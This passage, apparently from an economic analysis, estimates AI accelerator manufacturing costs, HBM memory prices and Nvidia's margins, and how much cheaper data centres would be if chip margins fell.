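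AMD's 2023 results show how little profit a chip designer can have left after paying for all this. Its revenue was $23 billion and its production costs were $12 billion, for a gross margin of nearly half. It spent $6 billion on research and development, and after other expenses its operating profit was only $0.4 billion. If AMD had sold its products at manufacturing cost, it would have had nothing left from those sales to cover research and its other expenses.

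Development cost per unit also depends heavily on how many units a company makes. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon shipped just under 1.1 million units of Trainium2, its main accelerator at the time, in 2025. If Amazon had spent $10 billion on the design, that would be over $9,000 per chip. It presumably spent far less, but a company with Amazon's volume has to develop its chips much more cheaply than Nvidia to match Nvidia's total cost.

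The manufacturing cost also leaves out working chips that never sell, because the cost per good unit accounts only for failures in the factory. In 2025 AMD wrote off $800 million of MI308X accelerators because of export controls. It later obtained licences and reversed $360 million of that. The remaining $440 million equals about 6% of the $7.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates AMD earned from accelerators that year.

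In the short run, Nvidia could accept a price that does not repay the $10 billion, because it has already spent the money. But forecasts that span several generations have to include development costs in the floor.

### Dearer memory raises the floor

The manufacturing cost is made up of other companies' prices, so it can rise even if the accelerator hasn't changed. Memory prices matter most, because memory was the largest expense even before the price increases of 2026.

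The 52% and 63% quoted earlier for memory's share of component spending are central estimates. Epoch AI gives two ranges for each. The narrower range covers cases where memory costs much more or much less than expected and everything else costs the expected amount. The wider range covers cases where the costs of all the other components are also far from expected, but in the opposite direction from memory's.

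| Memory's share of component spending | Central estimate | Only memory's cost varies | All costs vary at extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 52% | 48–56% | 42–62% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |

The narrow ranges do not overlap, but the wide ones overlap between 54% and 62%. If memory's share stayed flat, Epoch AI must have greatly underestimated its relative cost in 2024 and greatly overestimated it in 2025. An error in its method would more likely push both figures the same way, so the rise is probably real. Over the same period, packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed at 13–14%.

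The four big US designers spent $12.1 billion on HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025. Much of the increase came from volume, because the designers made more chips and put more memory on each one. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and its B300 has 288.

Each extra dollar per gigabyte in the price of HBM adds about $240 to the manufacturing cost of a B200. Of this, $192 pays for memory in the working accelerator and $48 for memory lost in failed packages, assuming that 80% of packages work. If the price of HBM doubled from $15 to $30 per gigabyte, the memory would cost $5,800 instead of $2,900, and the losses would grow by about $760. The manufacturing cost would rise from $6,400 to about $10,100, and the cost of a quintillion FLOP from 5.1 to 8 cents. Doubling the price of wafers would add only about $1,100.

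The deeper floor would stay at $3,200 as long as the memory cost no more to make. The memory makers' margin would rise from 50% to 75%. If Nvidia still charged $35,000, its margin would drop from 82% to 71%, and some of its profit would go to SK hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Further signs of such a shift appeared in late 2026. HBM contracts are private, so outsiders have to estimate prices from forecasts and company statements. Micron has signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM output at the sharply higher prices mentioned above. Bernstein's forecast of $53 per gigabyte also seems plausible given Micron's finances. If HBM still cost $7.50 per gigabyte to make and earned Micron's current average margin of 87%, it would sell for about $58. This is only a rough check, because HBM4 probably costs more to make than the older memory in the B200, and HBM's margin is below Micron's average.

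SK hynix has gone further in setting its future prices in advance. A Chinese account of its October investor call, 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), describes supply agreements with 14 customers, usually lasting five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers pay deposits, and the price can move only within an agreed range. If the bottom of that range is high, chip designers could keep paying more for memory for some time after the shortage ends.

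Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, adds that SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake the older HBM3E in volume and revenue in the last quarter of 2026. The floor therefore increasingly depends on the price of HBM4, the type of memory in Rubin. The rough estimate of $9,800 to $12,200 for a Rubin GPU is based on a memory price of about $17 per gigabyte. The table below changes only the price of the GPU's 288 gigabytes of memory.

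| HBM4 price per gigabyte | Cost of one Rubin GPU | Nvidia's margin at $55,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | $9,800–12,200 | 78–82% |
| $30 | $13,500–15,900 | 71–75% |
| $53 | $20,200–22,600 | 59–63% |

These costs are slightly too low at the higher memory prices, because they leave out the extra cost of memory lost in failed packages. Rubin's logic dies also use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs about $20,000 on that process, compared with $17,500 on the process family used for Blackwell. For dies of the same size and yield as the B200's, this adds less than $200 per accelerator, which is small compared with the cost of the memory.

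Designers can limit the cost of memory by using less of it. On its October call, SK hynix discussed customers who were switching from 12-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones, which lets them build more accelerators from a limited supply. With the same type of layer, an accelerator would carry a third less memory. For a chip with Rubin's 288 gigabytes, that would save about $5,100 at $53 per gigabyte. The chip would also have less room for large models, which could lower its utilisation and offset part of the saving. SK hynix expects denser layers in the next version, HBM4E, to make up for much of the lost capacity.

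### Three floors for one accelerator

A price forecast can use any of three floors. The first assumes that suppliers earn no margin. It shows how much of the price is profit somewhere along the supply chain, but suppliers could not stay in business at that level. The second includes suppliers' current margins and is the manufacturing-cost floor defined at the start. The third adds development costs to the second, which brings it closer to the price Nvidia would need to keep producing new generations, though it still leaves out sales costs and a return for Nvidia's investors.

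The table spreads the $10 billion development figure over 4.5–5.0 million units. The costs per FLOP assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and four years of use, as before.

| Floor for one B200 | HBM at $15 per gigabyte | HBM at $30 per gigabyte | Cents per quintillion FLOP, HBM at $15 | $35,000 price ÷ floor, HBM at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers at zero margin | $3,200 | $3,200 | 2.5 | 11 |
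| Suppliers at current margins | $6,400 | $10,100 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Current margins plus development | $8,400–8,600 | $12,100–12,300 | 6.7–6.8 | 4.1–4.2 |

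## How much cheaper would a whole data centre be if chip margins fell?

Accelerators are only part of the cost of a data centre, which also needs servers, a network, buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. None of these gets cheaper when a chip designer cuts its margin, so if accelerator prices fell fivefold, the cost of the whole system would fall by much less than fivefold.

The *all-in cost* covers the whole computing system. If a share *s* of it goes on the chip seller's products, and a fraction *m* of what those products cost is margin that could disappear, then

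new all-in cost = old all-in cost × (1 − *s* × *m*).

Suppose accelerators make up 40% of the all-in cost and sell for five times what they cost to make, so the margin *m* is 80%. Selling them at manufacturing cost would cut the all-in cost by 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. This would make the data centre only about 1.5 times cheaper, even though the accelerators would be five times cheaper. If the accelerators were free, the other 60% of the all-in cost would remain.

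If the margin shrinks but does not vanish, *m* is the fraction by which the chip price falls. When the gross margin drops from *a* to *b*, *m* = 1 − (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*). A drop from 80% to 50% cuts the chip price by 60% and the all-in cost in this example by 24%, which is three-quarters of the saving from eliminating the margin entirely.

### What a gigawatt costs

The industry usually measures large AI data centres by the electrical power they can draw. The most recent detailed cost estimate, published by Bernstein in October 2026 and reported in 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), is $39.5 billion for one gigawatt of capacity with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. This covers 3,557 racks at $7.52 million each, with 72 GPUs per rack, or about 256,000 GPUs in total.

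| Part of a one-gigawatt Rubin data centre | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPUs, without their HBM | $14.1 billion |
| HBM | $2.5 billion |
| Other memory and storage | $3.9 billion |
| Networking | $4.2 billion |
| CPUs, rack cooling and other rack parts | $2.1 billion |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion |
| Power equipment | $3.2 billion |
| Cooling plant | $1.8 billion |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | $3.2 billion |
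| Total | $39.5 billion |

Bernstein prices the GPU at $55,000 and the HBM separately at about $9,700 per GPU, for a total of about $64,700. The earlier calculations for Rubin treated $55,000 as the price of the whole package, including HBM.

Other recent estimates are fairly close. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates about $41 billion per gigawatt, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for property and power. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but a data centre also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in its power equipment. With the 14% overhead that Epoch AI assumes in its model of annual costs, its estimate becomes about $39 billion per gigawatt of total supply.

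Some of the disagreement comes from memory prices. In June 2026, Bernstein estimated that a Rubin rack cost $9.1 million and a gigawatt of capacity $47.3 billion, according to 卜淑情 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October it had cut its assumed price for HBM4 to $30.60 per gigabyte, below the $53 it had forecast for 2027, reduced the storage in each rack by about three-quarters, and stopped counting external storage. Most of the fall in its estimate per gigawatt, from $47.3 billion to $39.5 billion, therefore reflects new assumptions about the same machine. Bernstein warns that volatile memory prices may soon force another revision.

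Nvidia's own figure is higher, at $50–60 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report, contrasts this with Bernstein's estimate at the time of $35 billion for Blackwell racks. Bernstein suggested that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive generations. With a higher total, removing the same chip margin would reduce the cost by a smaller percentage.

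### How much of the cost is margin

Bernstein assumes that Nvidia earns a margin of about 70%. On $14.1 billion of GPUs, that comes to $9.9 billion, or 25% of the cost of the data centre.

The manufacturing-cost floor gives a somewhat larger saving. The Superchip estimate published by Digital Citizen works out to about $7,300 per Rubin GPU, excluding HBM. Adding 288 gigabytes of HBM at $30.60 per gigabyte brings the manufacturing cost to $16,100, a quarter of the $64,700 price. Selling every GPU at that cost would save $12.4 billion per gigawatt, or 32%.

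The two results differ because a 70% margin implies that a Rubin GPU costs $16,500 to make even before counting its memory, more than twice the $7,300 above. Bernstein may be using a margin close to Nvidia's lower company-wide one, and the Superchip estimate is uncertain. Both results are consistent with a saving of between a quarter and a third.

The result for Blackwell is nearly the same. Bernstein estimates the price of a GB200 GPU, the version of the B200 sold in 72-GPU racks, at close to $30,000 without memory, and HBM adds roughly $4,300. Bernstein's 2025 figures of $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack, including the rack's share of the building, imply about 427,000 of these GPUs per gigawatt. Bernstein now estimates that a gigawatt costs $36.5 billion. If each GPU sold for its $6,400 production cost, that total would fall by about a third.

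Nvidia also sells CPUs and network equipment, and its margin on those could fall too. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts Nvidia's margin at about 75% and says that Nvidia earns a margin on the whole system, including switches, system memory, cables and connectors. If the entire price of a Rubin rack carried a 75% margin, removing it would halve the cost of the data centre. This is an upper limit on the saving, because Bernstein prices the memory beside the CPUs at market rates and some of the network equipment comes from other companies.

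### Why estimates range from 25% to 62%

Three other estimates of the saving, from online discussions of AI forecasts, are up to 62%, 30–60%, and about a quarter. They differ mainly in their assumptions about which products have margins that could be removed and how much the rest of the data centre costs.

The 62% figure is for a campus of 100,000 H100s. In a reference design for a smaller cluster, servers cost $33,800 per chip and networking $8,200. The campus's larger network adds perhaps $2,000, and land, buildings, power and cooling another $5,000, for a total of $49,000 per chip. If 90% of the server price were margin, removing it would save $30,400 per chip, or 62% of the total.

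Ninety per cent is a deliberately extreme assumption, because a server contains CPUs, memory, a chassis and power supplies as well as accelerators, and other companies make many of these parts at much lower margins. An H100 that costs $3,100 to make would sell for about $20,700 at an 85% margin. Removing only that margin saves $17,600, which is 36% of $49,000.

The $5,000 for buildings and power also looks too low. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so it needs 1.75 kilowatts of supply. Bernstein puts the cost of everything outside the racks at $12.7 billion per gigawatt, or about $22,000 for each H100. That raises the total to $66,000 per chip. The extreme case then saves 46%, and removing the chip margin alone saves 27%.

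The range of 30–60% comes from the same formula, with the accelerators' share of the total cost left open. At a chip margin of 80%, that range corresponds to a share between 38% and 75%. In Bernstein's figures for Rubin, the GPUs and their memory make up 42% of the total, near the low end. A share near 75% is plausible only if whole racks carry Nvidia's margin.

The estimate of a 25% saving starts from a data centre that costs about $50 billion per gigawatt, including $22 billion of Nvidia products. Removing Nvidia's entire 75% margin would save $16.5 billion, or 33% of the total, rather than 25%. The estimate would be right if the margin fell to about 42%, which is arguably more realistic than zero. Bernstein's October figures also give 25%, but with a smaller share of the cost going to Nvidia.

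| Case | Share of all-in cost (*s*) | Removable margin (*m*) | Saving | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 campus, whole server at an extreme margin | 69% | 90% | 62% | 2.6 |
| Nvidia products, $22 billion of $50 billion | 44% | 75% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Rubin GPUs without HBM, Bernstein's margin | 36% | 70% | 25% | 1.3 |
| Rubin GPUs with HBM, at manufacturing cost | 42% | 75% | 32% | 1.5 |
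| Entire Rubin rack | 68% | 75% | 51% | 2.0 |

The best-supported estimate is a saving of about 30% if Nvidia's margin disappears from the accelerators alone. A saving of 50% would require its margin to disappear from the rest of the rack too. The 2026 figures don't support a saving of 62%.

### What Google saves already

Google's TPU is a partial test, because Google pays Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's. Bernstein assumes Broadcom's margin is 55% and estimates that a TPU v7 chip costs Google about $22,000 without memory.

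A rack of 64 TPUs costs $2.69 million, little more than a third of the price of a Rubin rack. Yet a gigawatt of TPUs costs $39.0 billion, only $0.5 billion less than a gigawatt of Rubin. A TPU rack draws about 80 kilowatts, compared with 220 for a Rubin rack, so a gigawatt can run far more TPU racks (9,783). Cost per gigawatt is a poor way to compare different chips because it leaves out how much arithmetic each gigawatt performs.

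Cost per chip and speed per chip are more informative. Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's all-in cost of owning and running a TPU v7 is about 44% below that of a GB200, while its peak speed is about 10% lower, so Google would pay 38% less per unit of peak speed. Bernstein puts the hourly cost at $1.29 for the TPU and $1.77 for the GB200, which is only 19% less per unit of peak speed. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) uses an internal TPU cost of $1.03 an hour for Google. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about what the TPU costs.

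Part of that gap comes from the TPU's different design and cheaper network, not from margin. Still, the gap suggests that an all-in saving of a fifth to two-fifths is achievable in practice. Google has less to gain from falling margins. Removing Broadcom's 55% margin from the price of the chips would cut the cost of a gigawatt of TPUs by $7.6 billion, or 19%.

### Electricity

Electricity is cheap compared with accelerators at their current prices. A B200 and its share of the servers, network and cooling use about 2 kilowatts. Powering them continuously for four years costs about $4,900 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 14% of a $35,000 selling price but 77% of the $6,400 it costs to make the chip.

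Both inputs are a little low. A gigawatt shared among 427,000 GPUs is 2.3 kilowatts each, and Epoch AI estimates that the average industrial electricity price in places with data centres is 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. With these figures, the four-year electricity bill per GPU rises to about $6,700, slightly more than the chip's production cost. But data centres do not always draw full power, and at the 71% average load that Epoch AI assumes, the bill drops to $4,800.

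Rubin uses more power per GPU, 3.9 kilowatts on Bernstein's figures. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for four years of continuous use costs $11,400, compared with $16,100 to make the GPU and its memory.

Bernstein estimates that electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $1.3 billion a year, even at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spreading the $39.5 billion construction cost evenly over six years gives $6.6 billion a year, five times as much. If Nvidia sold its GPUs at manufacturing cost, the annual construction cost would fall to $4.5 billion, and electricity would still cost less than a third of that. Electricity would then cost about as much as the chips, but it would remain a modest part of the total because servers, networks and buildings make up so much of the rest.

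How long the hardware lasts has a larger effect. Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of a gigawatt of GB200 servers at $8.5 billion, including a return on the money invested. That would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Replacing servers early could easily cost an owner more than they would save if Nvidia's margin disappeared.

### All-in cost per FLOP

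The table below converts Bernstein's costs for a one-gigawatt data centre into cost per FLOP, with the usual assumptions of 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and four years of use. The first row covers only the chip. Buildings and power equipment outlast several generations of chips, so each GPU's cost includes only four years of their assumed 15-year life. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour at full load.

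| Cost per Rubin GPU over four years | At today's price | At the floor | Cents per quintillion FLOP, today | Cents per quintillion FLOP, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and HBM | $64,700 | $16,100 | 32 | 8 |
| Networking | $16,300 | $16,300 | 8 | 8 |
| Other memory and storage | $15,400 | $15,400 | 8 | 8 |
| CPUs, rack cooling and other rack parts | $8,100 | $8,100 | 4 | 4 |
| Buildings, power and cooling plant | $13,200 | $13,200 | 7 | 7 |
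| Electricity | $11,400 | $11,400 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | $129,100 | $80,500 | 64 | 40 |

If the GPU's price falls to a quarter, the purchase cost of the whole data centre falls by 32% and the all-in amortised cost of a FLOP falls by 38%. The amortised saving is larger because the chips have to be replaced after four years, whereas the building keeps most of its value.

The table excludes interest, which Epoch AI accounts for by charging 24% of server costs and 13% of building costs every year. Applying those rates to the same gigawatt gives 68 cents at today's price and 45 cents at the floor, a saving of 34%. At 30% utilisation, which Patel and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs, the table's totals would be 85 and 53 cents.

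At the floor, the GPU accounts for a fifth of the cost. Networking, buildings and electricity make up half, and the rest of the rack makes up the remainder. Halving the power that each GPU and its supporting equipment needed would then cut the cost of buildings and electricity by about $12,300 per GPU, more than the $8,100 saved by halving the GPU's manufacturing cost.

Margins on networking and CPUs, and on memory and storage, could also fall. If Nvidia supplied all the networking and CPUs at a 70% margin and gave up that margin too, the all-in cost would drop to about 33 cents, roughly half of today's. HBM, processor memory and storage together cost $6.4 billion per gigawatt, 16% of the total. If their makers' gross margins fell from 80% to 50%, the data centre would cost about 10% less to build, regardless of Nvidia's margin.

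A new generation of chips can lower the cost of computing speed more than removing the whole GPU margin would. Rubin has 3.5 times Blackwell's 8-bit speed, but a gigawatt holds fewer Rubin racks, so the advantage per gigawatt is about 2.1-fold. A gigawatt of Rubin also costs about 8% more to build. Each unit of 8-bit speed therefore costs roughly half as much to build as it did with Blackwell, whereas removing the margin would cut the cost by a third. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, a gigawatt of Rubin is slightly slower than one of Blackwell, and each unit of speed costs about 13% more.

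Developers that rent compute also pay the cloud company's margin. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 podcast interview, Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, including the data centre, networking, staff, spare parts and credit. Nvidia's margin accounts for about 40 cents of that if the chip cost $3,100 to make and sold for $20,700. Without it, the hourly cost would be around $1.00. But Patel had seen AI labs sign contracts at up to $2.40 an hour, because compute was scarce. At that rent, the cloud company keeps $1.00 an hour, and it would have little reason to pass on a 40-cent saving while customers were still competing for its chips.

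## What keeps chip margins high, and what could lower them?

Removing Nvidia's margin from its accelerators would make a data centre roughly 30% cheaper to build, but a seller gives up margin only when it has to. Nvidia's accounts contain little sign so far that it has had to. Its financial year ends in late January, so the "year to January 2026" covers most of 2025. The table gives the gross margins from Nvidia (2026) and the company's other filings, followed by its forecasts.

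| Period | Gross margin | Price ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | 56.9% | 2.3 |
| Year to January 2024 | 72.7% | 3.7 |
| Year to January 2025 | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| Year to January 2026 | 71.1% | 3.5 |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% | 3.4–3.6 |
| Year to January 2028 (forecast) | 72–73% | 3.6–3.7 |

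Nvidia's margin was low in the year to January 2023 because gaming chip sales slumped and it had to write down unsold stock. The dip three years later was also partly due to a one-off loss. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the US restricted exports of its H20 accelerator to China. Without the charge, that year's margin would have been about 73%, so the charge explains half of the fall from 75%.

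The forecast decline has a different cause. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress attributed it to "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected margins to reach their lowest point around the end of 2026. As in the earlier Rubin example, the gap between price and cost would narrow without buyers paying less.

### Why the company's margin is lower than the chip's

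A B200 that sells for $35,000 and costs $6,400 to produce has a margin of 82%, well above any in the table. Lower-margin gaming products explain a little of the difference. S&P Global (2026) put the gross margin on gaming products at 58.5% in the quarter to July 2026. If everything Nvidia sold outside data centres that quarter earned the same margin, its data centre business had a margin of about 76%.

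Most of the remaining six points probably come from lower margins on whole systems. If accelerators make up 60% of Nvidia's data centre revenue and have an 82% margin, the rest must have a margin of about 67% to bring the average to 76%.

Systems have become a bigger part of Nvidia's business. Its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reports that quarterly networking revenue grew 263% in a year, to $11.0 billion, while revenue from computing products grew 58%. Networking's share of data centre revenue therefore rose from about 9% to 18%. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia attributed the rest of the margin decline in the year to January 2026 to the move from Hopper systems to broader Blackwell ones.

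A company can make more profit on a larger sale even if its average margin is lower. Nvidia told investors that it could earn about $18 billion per gigawatt of data centre with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. Anyone who treats the company-wide margin as the margin on a chip will therefore underestimate how far the chip's price could fall, and may also mistake a change in what Nvidia sells for a change in how much competition it faces.

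### Scarcity

One explanation for the high margin is that shortages of memory and packaging keep the supply of accelerators more or less fixed for a year or longer.

Suppose Nvidia can make five million GPUs, and buyers want exactly that many at $35,000 each. If Nvidia cut the price to $20,000, buyers might want eight million. It would still have only five million to sell, so three million orders would have to wait. The buyers who got GPUs would save $75 billion in total, but the world would have no more compute.

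Epoch AI assessed how tight the main inputs were in 2025 by estimating the share of world logic, memory and packaging supply that went into accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Because chips take months to make, it counted logic wafers from about 16 weeks before a chip shipped and packaging from about eight weeks before. The four companies took over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production.

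In 2025, an AI chip designer that wanted more logic could have outbid phone and laptop makers, but for memory and packaging it would have been bidding almost entirely against other AI chip makers. The estimate relies on unit sales inferred from revenue, and it leaves out parts that Google and Amazon held in stock, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

Logic manufacturing capacity has since become scarce too. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre process would exceed capacity in the second half of 2026 because all the major accelerator designers were moving to it at once.

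Nvidia also describes its sales as limited by supply. In August 2026 it said that customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth the following year but that it had parts for only about 70%. It expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until January 2028.

Scarcity explains why accelerators are expensive, but not why Nvidia keeps most of the money. If memory is in short supply, its makers should be able to raise prices enough to shrink chip designers' profits. They began to do this in 2026, and Nvidia's forecast margin fell by about three percentage points. TSMC has mostly held back from raising prices. Nishball and colleagues argue that it could charge far more for its 3-nanometre wafers but puts long-term customer relationships first.

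They think Nvidia, too, charges less than it could. By their estimate, a cloud company needs to charge $4.92 an hour for a Rubin GPU to earn its usual return of about 15.6% a year. At that rent, customers would pay 28 cents per hour for each petaFLOP/s of 8-bit speed, compared with about 70 cents on the older GB300. Rubin could rent for as much as $12.25 an hour before the GB300 became the better deal. On this account, Nvidia could raise its server prices by about 40% and still find buyers, which would lift a 75% margin to 82%.

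The $12.25 ceiling is generous because it assumes that GB300 rents would stay at 70 cents after millions of faster chips arrived, and that customers value peak 8-bit speed equally on both chips. But even a much lower ceiling would leave a gap, and that money is going to companies other than Nvidia. Nishball and colleagues point to cloud companies, memory makers and, above all, AI developers. They estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% within months.

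### Market power

Scarce parts matter more to Nvidia's customers because many of them can't easily switch to another company's chips. The usual obstacle is software. Developers have spent nearly two decades writing AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to other hardware takes engineers and time. Nishball and colleagues also credit Nvidia with more reliable deployments, and think the alternatives are not yet fully interchangeable with its chips for frontier work.

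Nvidia's network equipment provides more direct evidence. Nishball and colleagues surveyed cloud providers and found that one Nvidia switch, the SN5610, could cost a *neocloud* (a newer company that specialises in renting out GPUs) twice as much as one of the largest cloud companies. A shortage alone would raise the price for everyone. Nvidia can charge one customer double only if that customer has no better option. Neoclouds tend to lack the engineers to build networks from other suppliers' parts, so they buy Nvidia's complete package.

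Paying more for networking has a small effect on total cost, because networking is a modest part of it. In the analysts' example, a neocloud pays 94% more for its network than a large cloud company does, but only 10% more for the whole cluster. GPU prices vary much less between customers than network prices do.

Nvidia has also been reserving parts years ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the quarter to January 2026. They reached $119 billion by April and $279 billion by July, mainly because of memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. By October they were $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's production costs that quarter were about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of spending at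 that rate.

These contracts let Nvidia fill orders that its rivals can't. The advantage depends on the shortage, since a reservation is worth little when anyone can buy the same memory on the open market. Scarcity and market power are hard to separate here, because the scarce parts one firm reserves are unavailable to its rivals.

Higher component prices can even benefit the strongest buyer. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more for its wafers, and Nishball and colleagues believe he meant it, because Nvidia's competitors are less able to pay higher prices. Doubling wafer prices would add about $1,100 to the cost of a B200, which is 3% of a $35,000 selling price. For a rival selling similar hardware at $10,000, the same increase would be 11% of the price.

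More recently Nvidia has helped its customers pay. It has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI companies. It has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations connected with a campus in Ohio. OpenAI will lease data centres there, which must use Nvidia hardware with limited exceptions. Nvidia also guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income in return for a share of later revenue.

Support like this works partly as a discount. If a guarantee lowered a buyer's interest rate by two percentage points, the buyer would save around $1,400 on a $35,000 chip repaid over four years, or 4% of the price. This discount would not show up in Nvidia's gross margin, so competition could start to cost Nvidia money well before its reported margin fell.

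### Telling the two apart

A period of plentiful supply would be the clearest test of whether scarcity or software and networking keeps margins high. If scarcity is the main cause, margins should fall soon after memory and packaging stop running short; otherwise they should mostly hold. Supply has not been plentiful since the AI boom began. Nvidia's 56.9% margin in the year to January 2023, before the boom, is little evidence about accelerators because so much of its revenue then came from gaming.

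AMD competes with Nvidia for the same memory and packaging, so its margin on accelerators would also help show whether scarcity alone explains Nvidia's. If it does, the two margins should be about the same. But AMD does not publish a separate margin for accelerators, and its company-wide gross margin, just under 50% in 2023, mostly covers processors for PCs and servers.

Some evidence is also available from a third source, how chip prices respond to rising costs. If a shortage fixes the number of chips and the seller already charges the most that buyers will pay for that number, the seller has to absorb the whole increase when memory becomes more expensive, because a higher price would leave chips unsold. A monopolist that can vary its output passes on part of the increase (half, in the simplest textbook case).

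Nvidia expects to pass on at least the full increase in memory costs. A system that sells for $100 and costs $25 to make has a 75% margin. If higher memory prices raise the cost to $28.50, the margin falls to 71.5%, the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027. Nvidia forecasts a 72.5% margin for the following year. To reach it, Nvidia would have to charge $103.60, an increase of $3.60 to cover $3.50 in added cost. Nvidia also expects memory prices to rise further that year, which would require a larger price increase.

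The calculation is rough, because Nvidia will be selling more Rubin systems and fewer Blackwell ones by then. But if customers accept the new prices, they would evidently have paid more before. Unlike the two simple models, the view of Nishball and colleagues fits this. They think Nvidia sets prices by adding a customary margin to its costs, and charges less than it could during the shortage.

They suggest two reasons a company would do that. Higher GPU prices could attract antitrust regulators, who already take an interest in Nvidia, and could push customers to develop alternatives faster. If the second reason matters, rival chips, including those that have yet to win many sales, are already restraining Nvidia's prices.

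### What Google and Amazon pay for their own chips

Google's and Amazon's own accelerators are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because they need the same scarce parts as Nvidia's but don't carry Nvidia's margin.

In August 2026, Epoch AI compared the price-performance of 24 accelerators sold between 2023 and 2025. Chips differ in the number formats they handle best, so Epoch multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic gets the same score in either format. Epoch then divided the score by the chip's purchase price to get bit-operations per second per dollar.

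For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI used the prices customers paid. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips, so Epoch AI estimated what they paid to obtain them, which is the production cost plus the partner's margin. In the table, an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 has a value of 1.

| Accelerator | Performance per dollar | Margin included in the price |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | Nvidia's |
| GB200 | 1.8 | Nvidia's |
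| GB300 | 2.3 | Nvidia's |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 | Amazon's partners' |
| TPU v6e | 5.9 | Broadcom's |
| B200 at its $6,400 production cost | about 10 | None beyond the suppliers' |

The last row is not from the study, but it uses the same scale. A B200 performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 4 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At a production cost of $6,400, that is 6.25 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. The TPU v6e's score of 5.9 corresponds to 3.6 × 10¹², so one point on the scale is about 6.1 × 10¹¹ and the B200 scores 10.2. Across Epoch AI's range of production costs, $5,700 to $7,300, it would score between 9 and 11.5.

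Google therefore gets 3.3 times as much peak speed per dollar from a TPU v6e as a customer gets from a GB200. Better engineering doesn't seem to be the reason, because Nvidia's chip would deliver 1.7 times as much per dollar as the TPU if it sold at cost. A fairer comparison would also remove Broadcom's margin. If that margin were 40–55%, the TPU would score between 10 and 13, about level with the B200 or a little ahead. The two chips appear to cost about the same to make per unit of peak speed, and most of the difference in what their owners pay is margin.

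Google bought memory and packaging when supplies were tight in 2025, yet it paid a fraction of Nvidia's price for its finished chips. This is good evidence that a parts shortage does not by itself force up what a designer pays for a finished chip. A partner such as Broadcom has less bargaining power with Google than Nvidia has with its customers, because Google controls the design and writes the software.

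The TPU example is weaker evidence about what would happen to market prices. While compute is scarce, a TPU that costs Google $5,000 is worth much more than that. The shortage still creates a large profit on each chip, which Google can collect by renting the chip out.

Epoch AI similarly cautions that using procurement costs makes TPUs and Trainium look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. Comparing chips by peak speed also makes some look better than they are in practice, because the study doesn't account for memory capacity, networks or software, which all affect how much of the peak a customer can use. A TPU v6e, for example, has only 32 gigabytes of HBM, a sixth of what a B200 has, which keeps it cheap but makes it less convenient for large models.

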